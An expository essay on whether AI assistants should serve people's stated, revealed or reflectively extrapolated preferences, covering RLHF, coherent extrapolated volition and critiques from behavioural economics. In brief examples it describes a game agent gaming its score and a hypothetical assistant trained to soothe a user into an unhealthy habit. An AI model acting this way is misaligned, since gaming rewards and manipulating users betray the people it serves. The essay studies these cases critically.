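# Inferring what a person would want on reflection when intent and well-being are hard to define

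## Stated, revealed and extrapolated preferences

An AI assistant works on behalf of a person, called its principal. The principal's requests are an imperfect guide to what the assistant should achieve, because people phrase requests badly, lack relevant facts, regret what they asked for and change their minds. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed other targets: what the principal's choices suggest they want, what the principal would want with better information or more reflection, or what is good for the principal. These targets usually coincide, as when an assistant books the right train.

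*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which stated, revealed and extrapolated preferences differ. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

### What the assistant could serve

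Most of the definitions here follow *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which lists the candidate targets and gives objections to each. The last target is moral values, which matter most when an assistant's actions affect other people. Alice's dinner mainly affects Alice, so the other targets are enough for now.

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of options. "Alice prefers the burger to the salad" describes how Alice ranks the two, not which is better. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, so an assistant that follows her latest statement orders the burger. But Alice had earlier asked the assistant to refuse such requests because she expected to make them, and a rule of doing what she says doesn't determine which of the two statements to follow.

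A person's intent is what they are trying to bring about by a request, as distinct from its literal wording. The standard warning against literalism is King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for. Gabriel adds a modern example, an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. In Alice's case, tonight's message may mean that she has given up the diet, wants one evening off it, or is checking that the rule holds. An assistant that cannot tell should probably ask. But even a clear intention can be irrational or misinformed. If Alice sincerely means to abandon a diet that her health depends on, serving her intent means helping her do it.

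Alice's revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. In the simplest construction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. If Alice picked the salad on Monday and the burger on Friday from the same menu, each counts as at least as good as the other, which the construction treats as indifference. Alice is in conflict rather than indifferent, but the method cannot record the difference. A cruder observer would count her orders and, if she chose fast food nine evenings in ten, order fast food. But she also chose to set up the refusal rule, so her behaviour contains evidence on both sides. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since preferences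 may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to restricted options, as when someone who has had little comes not to want more.

An informed preference is what Alice would want if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well from them. If she thinks fast food has become safe for her because she has felt better this week, her informed preference is probably for something other than the burger. But it may well be for the burger if she made her rule after misreading a blood test.

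Extrapolated preference is the wider notion of what a person would want after some specified improvement in knowledge, reasoning or reflection, called the idealisation procedure. A modest procedure supplies missing facts. In a more demanding one, which the philosopher Richard Arneson described in 1989, a person deliberates thoroughly about her own preferences, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. (Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies extrapolation to humanity as a whole.) An assistant that served Alice's extrapolated preference would have to estimate what she would want after such deliberation. She might conclude that she wants a stricter rule, or that she had been treating health as the only thing that mattered and also wants a weekly burger with friends.

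Gabriel raises two objections to this family of targets. First, an assistant that corrects the preferences it observes is no longer just inferring them from evidence, because it also needs a standard for correcting them. Second, better information does not guarantee better ends. On David Hume's view of reason, a person with full knowledge can still want anything, including things that harm them, so Alice could know everything about arteries and still want the burger.

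### Three theories of well-being

The remaining target is Alice's well-being, or how well her life goes for her. Like a hypothetical preference, it is hard to define, because philosophers disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three families, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person in ways that do not reduce to pleasure or to getting what she wants. This classification is standard but contested, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

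Suppose the burgers would make Alice somewhat less healthy, but she would die of something unrelated before this caused her any pain. A hedonist would then have no objection to them. An objective list theorist who counts health as a good would object, but one who also counts autonomy, or living by one's own judgment, would have to weigh the harm to Alice's health against the fact that she decided for herself.

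Versions of desire theory differ on what the assistant should do. If only present desires count, it should order the fast food. If the theory adds up fulfilled desires over a whole life, it faces an objection from Parfit. Imagine a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. The theory implies that people should become addicted, because each dose fulfills a strong desire. A craving for fast food that returns each evening and is easy to satisfy raises the same problem. One repair is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which plausibly include Alice's wish to be healthy. But even a sincere desire of this kind may be a poor guide to what would be good for someone. For example, a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood might turn down work outside as a cook or a gardener, preferring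 to remain a monk because he has no conception of either alternative.

Desire theorists respond by counting the desires a person would have if fully informed. This differs from satisfying an informed or extrapolated preference, because on the informed desire theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person benefits only if she actually has the desire. If an informed Alice would want lentils but the actual Alice does not, giving her lentils fulfils no desire of hers. Anyone who insists that the lentils benefit her anyway has moved to an objective list theory and is using the hypothetical desire as evidence of what belongs on the list. So an assistant that overrides Alice because of what she would want if informed cannot rely on the desire theory alone to justify it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* distinguishes actual, informed and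 ideal preferences and argues that philosophers and welfare economists are justified in relying on the informed kind.

Even with a settled theory of well-being, we would still have to decide what others may do to promote a person's good. One can believe that the burger is bad for Alice and also that nobody, human or machine, may interfere with her dinner.

### How training turns judgements into a reward function

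AI developers rarely choose explicitly among these targets. They collect human judgements and fit a reward function to them, which represents what people want by assigning numbers to outcomes or actions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. In outline, people compare two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones people picked tend to score higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

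Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how choices relate to wants. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to choose what is better for them by their own lights but make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two responses A and B this becomes

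P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are their scores. If β is 1 and A scores one point more than B, people should pick A about 73% of the time; with a gap of three points, about 95%. When β is zero the choice is a coin toss. Training runs the formula backwards, from the observed choices to the scores that would best explain them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but still learn from the same kind of comparisons.

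Nobody asks Alice anything in this procedure. The people who compare responses are mostly paid raters, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters don't usually report what they would want as users either. They judge whether a response meets a criterion such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. The model therefore learns something closer to what raters consider a helpful reply to a message like Alice's than to anything about Alice. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe the method, as people usually do, as alignment with human preferences.

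The method also has trouble with preferences that change over time. In the standard formulation, training maximises the sum of rewards over successive steps, with the same reward function at each one, so the function cannot represent Alice scoring the burger differently in January and March.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is less reliable, since annotators agreed with each other only 51% of the time on that item, compared with about 85% on the first two. The sample is also biased towards the result because it consists of papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about training on human feedback. The review is therefore good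 evidence about that research tradition but weaker evidence about alignment research in general. It also doesn't cover the most recent training methods.

The second half of Alice's story shows the consequences of ignoring time. Suppose the developers had trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her health worries produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It would then support her fast-food habit, and Alice would end up genuinely content. The Alice who made the rule might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask whether such an assistant counts as aligned with her, and the answer depends on whether one uses her earlier or later preferences.

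### Starting person, moment and procedure

The alternative to serving either actual version of Alice is to estimate what she would want on reflection. Any such estimate requires choosing a starting person, a moment and an idealisation procedure, and each choice has several defensible options.

The starting person is Alice with some of her traits held fixed. Suppose she was given fast food as a treat on every good day of her childhood, and she is still attached to it. An assistant that keeps this attachment in its model of her will conclude that she values the burger for more than its taste. If it instead removes the attachment as an accident of upbringing, it has to explain why it keeps her wish to be healthy, which her past also shaped.

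Alice's preferences could be extrapolated from the day she made the rule, the evening she wants to break it, or some point in old age when she looks back on both. The choice can reverse the answer even when the facts are the same. If she learns tonight, correctly, that one meal does almost no harm, she may order it. Had she learned the same fact when she made the rule, she might have kept the rule anyway, reasoning, also correctly, that every lapse is only one meal.

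An assistant could imagine what Alice would want if she had more facts, if she had more facts and a calm week to think, or if she had tried each way of eating for a year. These versions of Alice may want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. When a person has no settled ranking of two options, there may be no single answer. More knowledge or reflection may uncover exactly one way to complete the ranking, but there may also be several ways, or none, because the goods at stake (here, perhaps, health and spontaneity) have no common measure.

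There are three views on how to handle this difficulty. The first is that an assistant should aim at what its principal would want after reflection, because an assistant with any simpler target would repeat the principal's mistakes. The second is that it should do what the principal asks for now and leave the reflecting to the principal. The third is that it should aim at the principal's continuing ability to form and pursue goals, at well-being, or at social norms such as the standards of a good assistant, rather than at preferences. Supporters of these views disagree on five questions: how genes, upbringing and culture shape what a person wants, and whether that makes the wants less the person's own; which of a person's past, present and future preferences should count; whether reflection would lead a person to one answer; whether behaviour reveals a person's preferences; and what happens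 when the assistant changes the preferences it serves.

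## The case for serving what a person would want after reflection

People who help each other already look past the literal request. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated online encyclopaedia entry on Eliezer Yudkowsky's later version of his proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper imagines what the friend would say on seeing inside, and brings the lemonade. In a variant, the orange juice is there but poisonous, and bringing it wouldn't help a friend who doesn't know about the poison.

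Supporters of extrapolation think an AI system should do the same, including when the problem is haste or an unnoticed motive rather than a missing fact. If Alice would predictably withdraw tonight's order after an hour's thought, an assistant that places it is acting on a judgement it can predict won't last. The argument gets stronger as results get harder to undo. Someone who told a very powerful AI to promote "liberal democratic values" would probably want to adjust the definition after more discussion, and Arbital asks whether they would want to be stuck with the first draft a million years later.

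### Brandt's and Railton's informed selves

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a psychological version of the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on the desire, without praise or scolding from others. The test does not require omniscience, because it uses only facts available from the science and evidence of the day.

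Vividness matters because a person can know a fact without it affecting what they want. Alice may be able to recite her doctor's figures on heart disease and feel nothing. Under Brandt's procedure, she would picture the illness and the pleasure of the meal equally vividly each time the craving came. The craving might fade if it comes from a childhood association between fast food and good days. If it survived, it would count as rational wherever it came from, because Brandt has no separate list of desires worth having.

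In two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton treats the informed person as an adviser to the actual one. He imagines an Alice who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He asks what she would want the actual Alice to want if she were about to be in the actual Alice's position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

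The assistant needs to consider what the informed Alice would advise the actual Alice to do, because knowledge changes what a person has reason to want for herself. Suppose a blood test would show whether fast food endangers Alice. The informed Alice already knows the result and has no use for the test, so an assistant that copied her wants would cancel the appointment. But she would want the actual Alice to go. Self-control makes a similar difference. The informed Alice might keep a freezer full of burgers, knowing that she will eat one a month, but want the actual Alice not to buy them because she would eat them all within days.

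*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, groups Yudkowsky's proposal with ideal adviser theories and asks whether the standard objections to those theories also apply to it. It argues that at least some versions of the proposal may avoid them, because a philosopher's ideal adviser is supposed to define what a person's good is, whereas an AI only needs a way to find out about it. That standard is much easier to meet, since an adviser who is sometimes wrong can still be good evidence. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents the stronger claim that what is right just is what the extrapolation would return. Anyone who holds that view can't use this reply, because they need the adviser to be right by definition.

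### Coherent extrapolated volition for one person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition".

Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what is wrong with just handing over box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will later wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the box with the diamond and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions lead to the same advice about the boxes, but not about the assistant that soothed Alice into contented fast-food eating. She ends up neither disappointed nor regretful, so only the last two descriptions, which concern what she was after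 and what she would have chosen had she known what was coming, can identify what went wrong. Yudkowsky builds his procedure on the last one, the counterfactual choice.

The procedure makes several changes to a model of the person. First, it gives the model more knowledge, which is the only change needed in Fred's case. It also has the model think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, given another week, see a simpler way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear, and prefer it.

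The procedure then makes the person more like the one they wished to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

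In the later version on Arbital, the corresponding change is greater reflectivity, meaning fuller self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing he does so out of goodness, might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions that showed bitterness towards the people who wear them. Self-control raises a further question, acknowledged in the entry, about which parts of a person should control which others. This question is nearly the whole problem for Alice, because the part of her that made the refusal rule and the part that wants dinner both have some claim to be in charge.

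The AI would predict the effects of these changes from a detailed model of the person's mind, without making them to the real person. It would estimate what she would think if she had the missing knowledge, reflected for a year, or had another fifty years to grow up. Yudkowsky wants the question to have a factual answer, however hard it is to estimate.

The view's supporters can also answer in this way Gabriel's complaint that correcting a preference takes a standard which the preference does not supply. On Yudkowsky's account, the person supplies the standard. If Alice imagines some outcome of the procedure and recoils, the judgement behind her recoil is part of what the procedure extrapolates. Defining wisdom as whatever Alice would call wisdom if she were wiser would be circular, but one can first ask what she would call wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then use that answer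 in the next round.

If designers instead wrote down a few good principles, he argues, they would leave out every human concern not on the list and have no way to recover if one of the principles was wrong. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm reviewed psychological and neuroeconomic evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, and similarly recommended ideal preference theories as a promising basis for machine ethics.

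The reply to Gabriel only partly succeeds. Somebody still has to choose the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that this choice matters even when designers draw everything else from people's own minds. The procedure also does not guarantee that a person will become kinder. It removes Fred's hatred because Fred wishes to be rid of it, but the hatred would remain in a man with no such wish, which is close to the point Gabriel takes from Hume.

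### How far to trust an extrapolation

Yudkowsky offered three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how reliable an extrapolation is. Spread is unpredictability, as when the system can tell only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

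The distance is short if Alice would cancel her order on hearing that her blood test was bad. It is medium if she would give up restaurants altogether, but only after years of study. Yudkowsky says that when there is too much spread or muddle, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess.

The word "coherent" refers to this restraint, even when the AI extrapolates only one person's wishes. Yudkowsky, quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that the AI should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that fit together, and elsewhere keep acceptable options open. He was not claiming that all of the wishes would fit together. When the AI combines many people's extrapolated wishes, they must also agree with one another, weighted by strength and clarity, after the AI has modelled how the people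 would influence each other as they matured.

Arbital applies the same restraint to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a helper could still see which topping the person picks when offered all three, estimate which one they would enjoy most, or let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. A more ambitious helper could work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If that depended heavily on how one explained the circle, the helper should go back to one of the simpler methods. Supporters of extrapolation can therefore accept some doubt about whether reflection has a single result, as long as it has one on important matters.

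### A goal defined by a hypothetical deliberation

Yudkowsky did not specify the central step, in which the AI takes what it knows of Fred's mind, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed a definition of this step precise enough to write as a program, although no real computer could finish running it. "Indirect normativity", a term Christiano takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it.

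The definition begins with a mathematical model of a particular person, fitted to a large body of data about them. The definition then places the modelled person in a simple imaginary environment, where they have vast computing power and as much time as they need to study, run simulations and change their mind. When they have finished, they write down a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and the AI's goal is to maximise those scores. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a commenter describes the modelled person as living inside the AI's goal definition, so that their decisions determine what the AI values.

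The AI only has to form beliefs about how the deliberation would end, not carry it out, much as a person can be confident that a long sum comes to more than a million without adding it up. Alice's assistant might have no idea what she would conclude about diet after a thousand years of thought and still be sure that she wouldn't decide to eat poison.

Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. He did not regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

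A reply on the same forum, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that the proposal formalises handing the work of extrapolating values to simulated humans but doesn't do that work. It suggests instead identifying the human decision procedure, idealising it by its own criteria, and giving the AI the result. The proposal does delegate the work, but that is also its appeal. Nobody has a theory of how to idealise a decision procedure, and Christiano's definition doesn't need one because the deliberator can develop it if it turns out to matter. The drawback is that everything depends on how well a human mind would function over a very long time in conditions no human has ever lived in. An AI could also be capable enough to gain power but still unable to reason well about such an abstract definition.

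Language models have made a much shorter version conceivable. Oleg Trott's *Alignment*, another LessWrong post, proposes telling a very good language model in plain English to do what a named person would have wanted it to do after considering the matter carefully for a while. The instruction refers to the person as they were before superintelligent AI existed. This is meant to remove the AI's reason to manipulate them, since changing their mind later would not change what they would have wanted then.

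One commenter identified the proposal as extrapolated volition for a single person, and added that choosing a goal is a separate problem from building a machine that reliably pursues it. Another pointed out that a model trained only to predict text will continue the instruction with whatever would probably follow it on the internet. If asked for blueprints of a working fusion power plant, such a model should produce fiction, because the internet contains no real ones. The internet also contains no records of what Alice would want after long reflection. Developers now train their assistants further to follow instructions, which weakens this objection. But if that training relies on raters' judgements, the assistant may describe what a rater thinks a thoughtful person would want instead of estimating what Alice would want.

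### The general form

All these proposals turn a person (p), a time (t) and an idealisation procedure (I) into a ranking of outcomes (≽):

F(p, t, I) = ≽

Here x ≽ y means outcome x ranks at least as high as outcome y. In Railton's version, the outcomes include what p comes to want, and the idealised person ranks the outcomes for p's sake.

| Proposal | Person (p) | Time (t) | Procedure (I) | What it leaves open |
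|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person, with whatever desires survive | The time of the desire under test | Repeated, vivid exposure to available facts | The order and length of the exposure |
| Railton | The actual person, whom an informed self advises | The actual person's present situation | Full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning | How the adviser compares very different lives |
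| Yudkowsky | The person, minus desires they would not want counted | When the AI begins its work | More knowledge, better thinking, growth towards the person they wished to be | How far to go, and which part of the self decides |
| Christiano | A model fitted to data about one human | When someone collects the data | Long deliberation with vast resources | Nearly everything, since the deliberator decides |
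| *Alignment* | Whomever the builder names | Some time before superintelligence | Careful consideration "for a while" | What those words mean, which the AI interprets |

A practical advantage of fixing p and t is that the assistant cannot improve its score by making Alice fond of burgers later, because the ranking depends on her as she was on the day she made her rule. A formal objective that privileges one reward function provides the same protection. Both approaches require a reason for giving that version of the person priority.

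The hardest part is deciding where the procedure should stop. Another commenter on Trott's post guesses that the result would stay fairly stable for someone twice as clever who thought for ten times as long with ten times the information, but might never settle if those resources grew without limit. He recommends stopping at a moderate amount. That is sensible engineering advice, but it rests on a guess about human psychology, and somebody still has to decide on Alice's behalf what "moderate" means.

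### When the result looks alien

A long enough extrapolation might produce an Alice whose conclusions the present Alice finds meaningless or repellent, and it is then unclear in what sense those conclusions are hers. Railton's theory partly addresses this by holding that nothing can be good for a person unless she would find it at least somewhat attractive when rational and aware. He thought any other account of her good would be alienated from her. This condition keeps the result close to what the informed Alice would want, though the actual Alice may still feel no attraction to it.

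The philosopher David Sobel suggested in 1994 that an adviser accustomed to near-perfect knowledge might look back at her old life as we would look at life after a severe brain injury, and wish her actual self dead. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that she sees her actual self as misinformed but not hopeless. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* attributes the despair to the human habit of weighing losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. The commenter argues that because this habit already produces circular choices in the laboratory, any workable extrapolation would have to replace it with a more consistent way of valuing outcomes. Either change might work, but both are made to avoid an unwelcome result, so the design of the procedure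 depends partly on judgements about which results are acceptable.

Yudkowsky's main reply is to give distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same rule, an extrapolated Alice could block an irreversible mistake but couldn't impose a diet that makes no sense to her. (In a revision to the same paper he withdrew these rules from the initial design, on the ground that they might make its own mistakes too hard to correct.)

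He also set a much stricter limit for human helpers. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, he wrote, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky exempted very powerful AI from this rule. He thought a genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish and then grants it on his orders is hardly better than a murderer. An assistant that knows Alice only from her messages is much more like the friend than the genie, because the worry about unreliable prediction fully applies to it.

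A further safeguard is to have someone inspect the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. But a good outcome may look appalling to people today. Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from much of America in 2000. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who extrapolate their own values and are horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. If they can veto what they see, they may reject a real improvement, but if they refuse to look, a fault in the procedure could destroy them. The dilemma is smaller for one person's everyday choices, because Alice can usually try a suggestion and change her mind.

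Some recent work appeals to reflection without the long extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for training AI to be competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding. They describe these standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, even though people's immediate feedback rewards flattery. Few people would find that result alien. But Kazeev and Phan use reflection only to help justify the standards, not to measure whether AI meets them. They check accuracy against external benchmarks, because they think that even asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false lets their existing opinions influence the answer.

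In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) base their case on the user's permission. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Alice's refusal rule is clearly consented guidance on the day she makes it, but less clearly so on the evening she withdraws it.

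Yudkowsky's own position has become more cautious. Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as a target for a very advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals, and calls it far too challenging for a first attempt. Even terms such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden, so the builders might first have to teach a system to understand reliably what they mean. The entry recommends starting with a "Task AGI", which performs limited jobs that people assign to it, at least if general AI is twenty years away or less. Everyone involved might then agree in advance to attempt extrapolation second. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky wrote that coherent extrapolated volition probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

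## The case for serving what a person now asks for

An assistant that cannot reliably work out what Alice would want on reflection can do what she asks and leave the reflecting to her. It need not take her words literally, so it still brings lemonade when there is no orange juice, and it still tells her about the poison. This view differs from extrapolation when Alice has heard the facts and still wants the burger. The assistant then orders it, even if it predicts that a wiser Alice would not want it.

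People usually know their own affairs better than their helpers do. Alice knows how her day went, whether tonight is a friend's birthday and how much a refusal would annoy her, and she mentions little of this in her messages. Her assistant may know more about cholesterol, and may have noticed that one lapse tends to lead to many more. But it can tell her this in a sentence or two, whereas she would struggle to tell it everything she knows about herself. It is therefore usually easier to inform Alice and let her decide than to inform the assistant well enough to decide for her.

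Alice may still decide badly, but the reply is that autonomy includes a right to err. If she could decide only when she decided well, somebody else would have the last word in every disagreement. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, discussed in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), define autonomy as the control a person has over her own evaluations and choices. They think "nudges", which steer people by exploiting quirks in how they decide, reduce that control, while rational persuasion leaves it intact. On their account, an assistant may argue with Alice about burgers, but it reduces her autonomy if it quietly moves the burger to the bottom of the list, even if the salad is better for her.

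Acting on inferred wishes also raises a worry about power. If the assistant refuses because burgers are bad for Alice, she can answer that it is her dinner, but if it refuses because she doesn't really want the burger, her protest becomes further evidence that she is confused. Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the child's good, without claiming that the child is mistaken in wanting it. Once a planner can describe people's choices as mistakes, overruling them looks like helping them get what they wanted all along. The company that designs an AI assistant's estimate of what users want would hold this power over every user, and no user could consult her idealised self to prove the estimate wrong.

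### The rational agent inside the person

Economists have had a similar argument about public policy. It applies to AI too because, as Smart and colleagues point out, AI researchers adopted economists' idea of inferring goals from behaviour, mostly without considering alternatives.

Conventional economists assume that people have stable preferences, and they measure success by how well those preferences are satisfied. Behavioural economists, who use psychology to study how people choose, have undermined that assumption. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. In a 1998 study closer to Alice's case, Daniel Read and Barbara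 van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery.

Many behavioural economists respond with what Hausman called preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and use that as the standard of welfare. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which are much the same advantages an extrapolated Alice has.

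Infante and colleagues object that this method pictures a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through hunger, inattention and dislike of losses. But nobody has explained in psychological terms how the inner agent reasons, or shown that its reasoning would produce a complete set of preferences. Infante and colleagues also argue against identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thought. They argue that the reflective system evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make decisions alone.

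They test the picture with a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, in which case his reasoning can't settle the choice. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish, and he can follow it without making an error in reasoning. Correcting every error in Joe's reasoning may therefore leave him just as influenced by the display.

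Even a person who wants to be consistent may have several ways to do it. Suppose someone can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure money. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, they go for the larger prize. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, multiplies the utility u of each outcome by its probability. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies

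0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000)

and the second implies the opposite. The economist Maurice Allais devised the problem, and Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, gave the inconsistent answers himself. Savage then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, saw that only eleven tickets made any difference, consulted his taste about those, and reversed his second answer. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his doing so, but they point out that he had brought in a third choice and let it settle the other two. A different line of reflection might have reversed the first answer instead.

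Hausman disputed the criticism and distinguished his view from that of the behavioural economists. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accepted that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification on other grounds. It argues that the method requires only that a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality), not that she reason in a particular way (procedural rationality), so it need not posit an inner agent. This answers the psychological objection. But valuing the mug consistently at $3.12 is as coherent as valuing it consistently at $7.12, so coherence alone cannot determine which price to use.

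The criticism doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since the prices give an objective ranking. Alice's misreading of her blood test is the same kind of mistake. The criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that a fully corrected Alice would have a settled ranking of burgers and salads. Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation partly avoids this objection because it leaves a question undecided when the extrapolated wishes are too muddled. But if Infante and colleagues are right, it would leave questions about much of everyday life undecided.

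### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden, the third of these economists, has spent much of his career on an alternative. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he calls the failures of rational choice theory systemic. He thinks the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences. He cites, among other evidence, experiments in which people choose between the same two options twice within a few minutes and change their choice about a quarter of the time.

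In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty and, after hesitating, buys one. Suppose that, unknown to him, he would have walked past if the drinks had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is then unstable, and no amount of reflection would reveal a firmer one. Yet he values being able to buy the drink, and continues to value this when he reflects on it. A person can therefore want, on reflection, the freedom to act on preferences they have not thought through.

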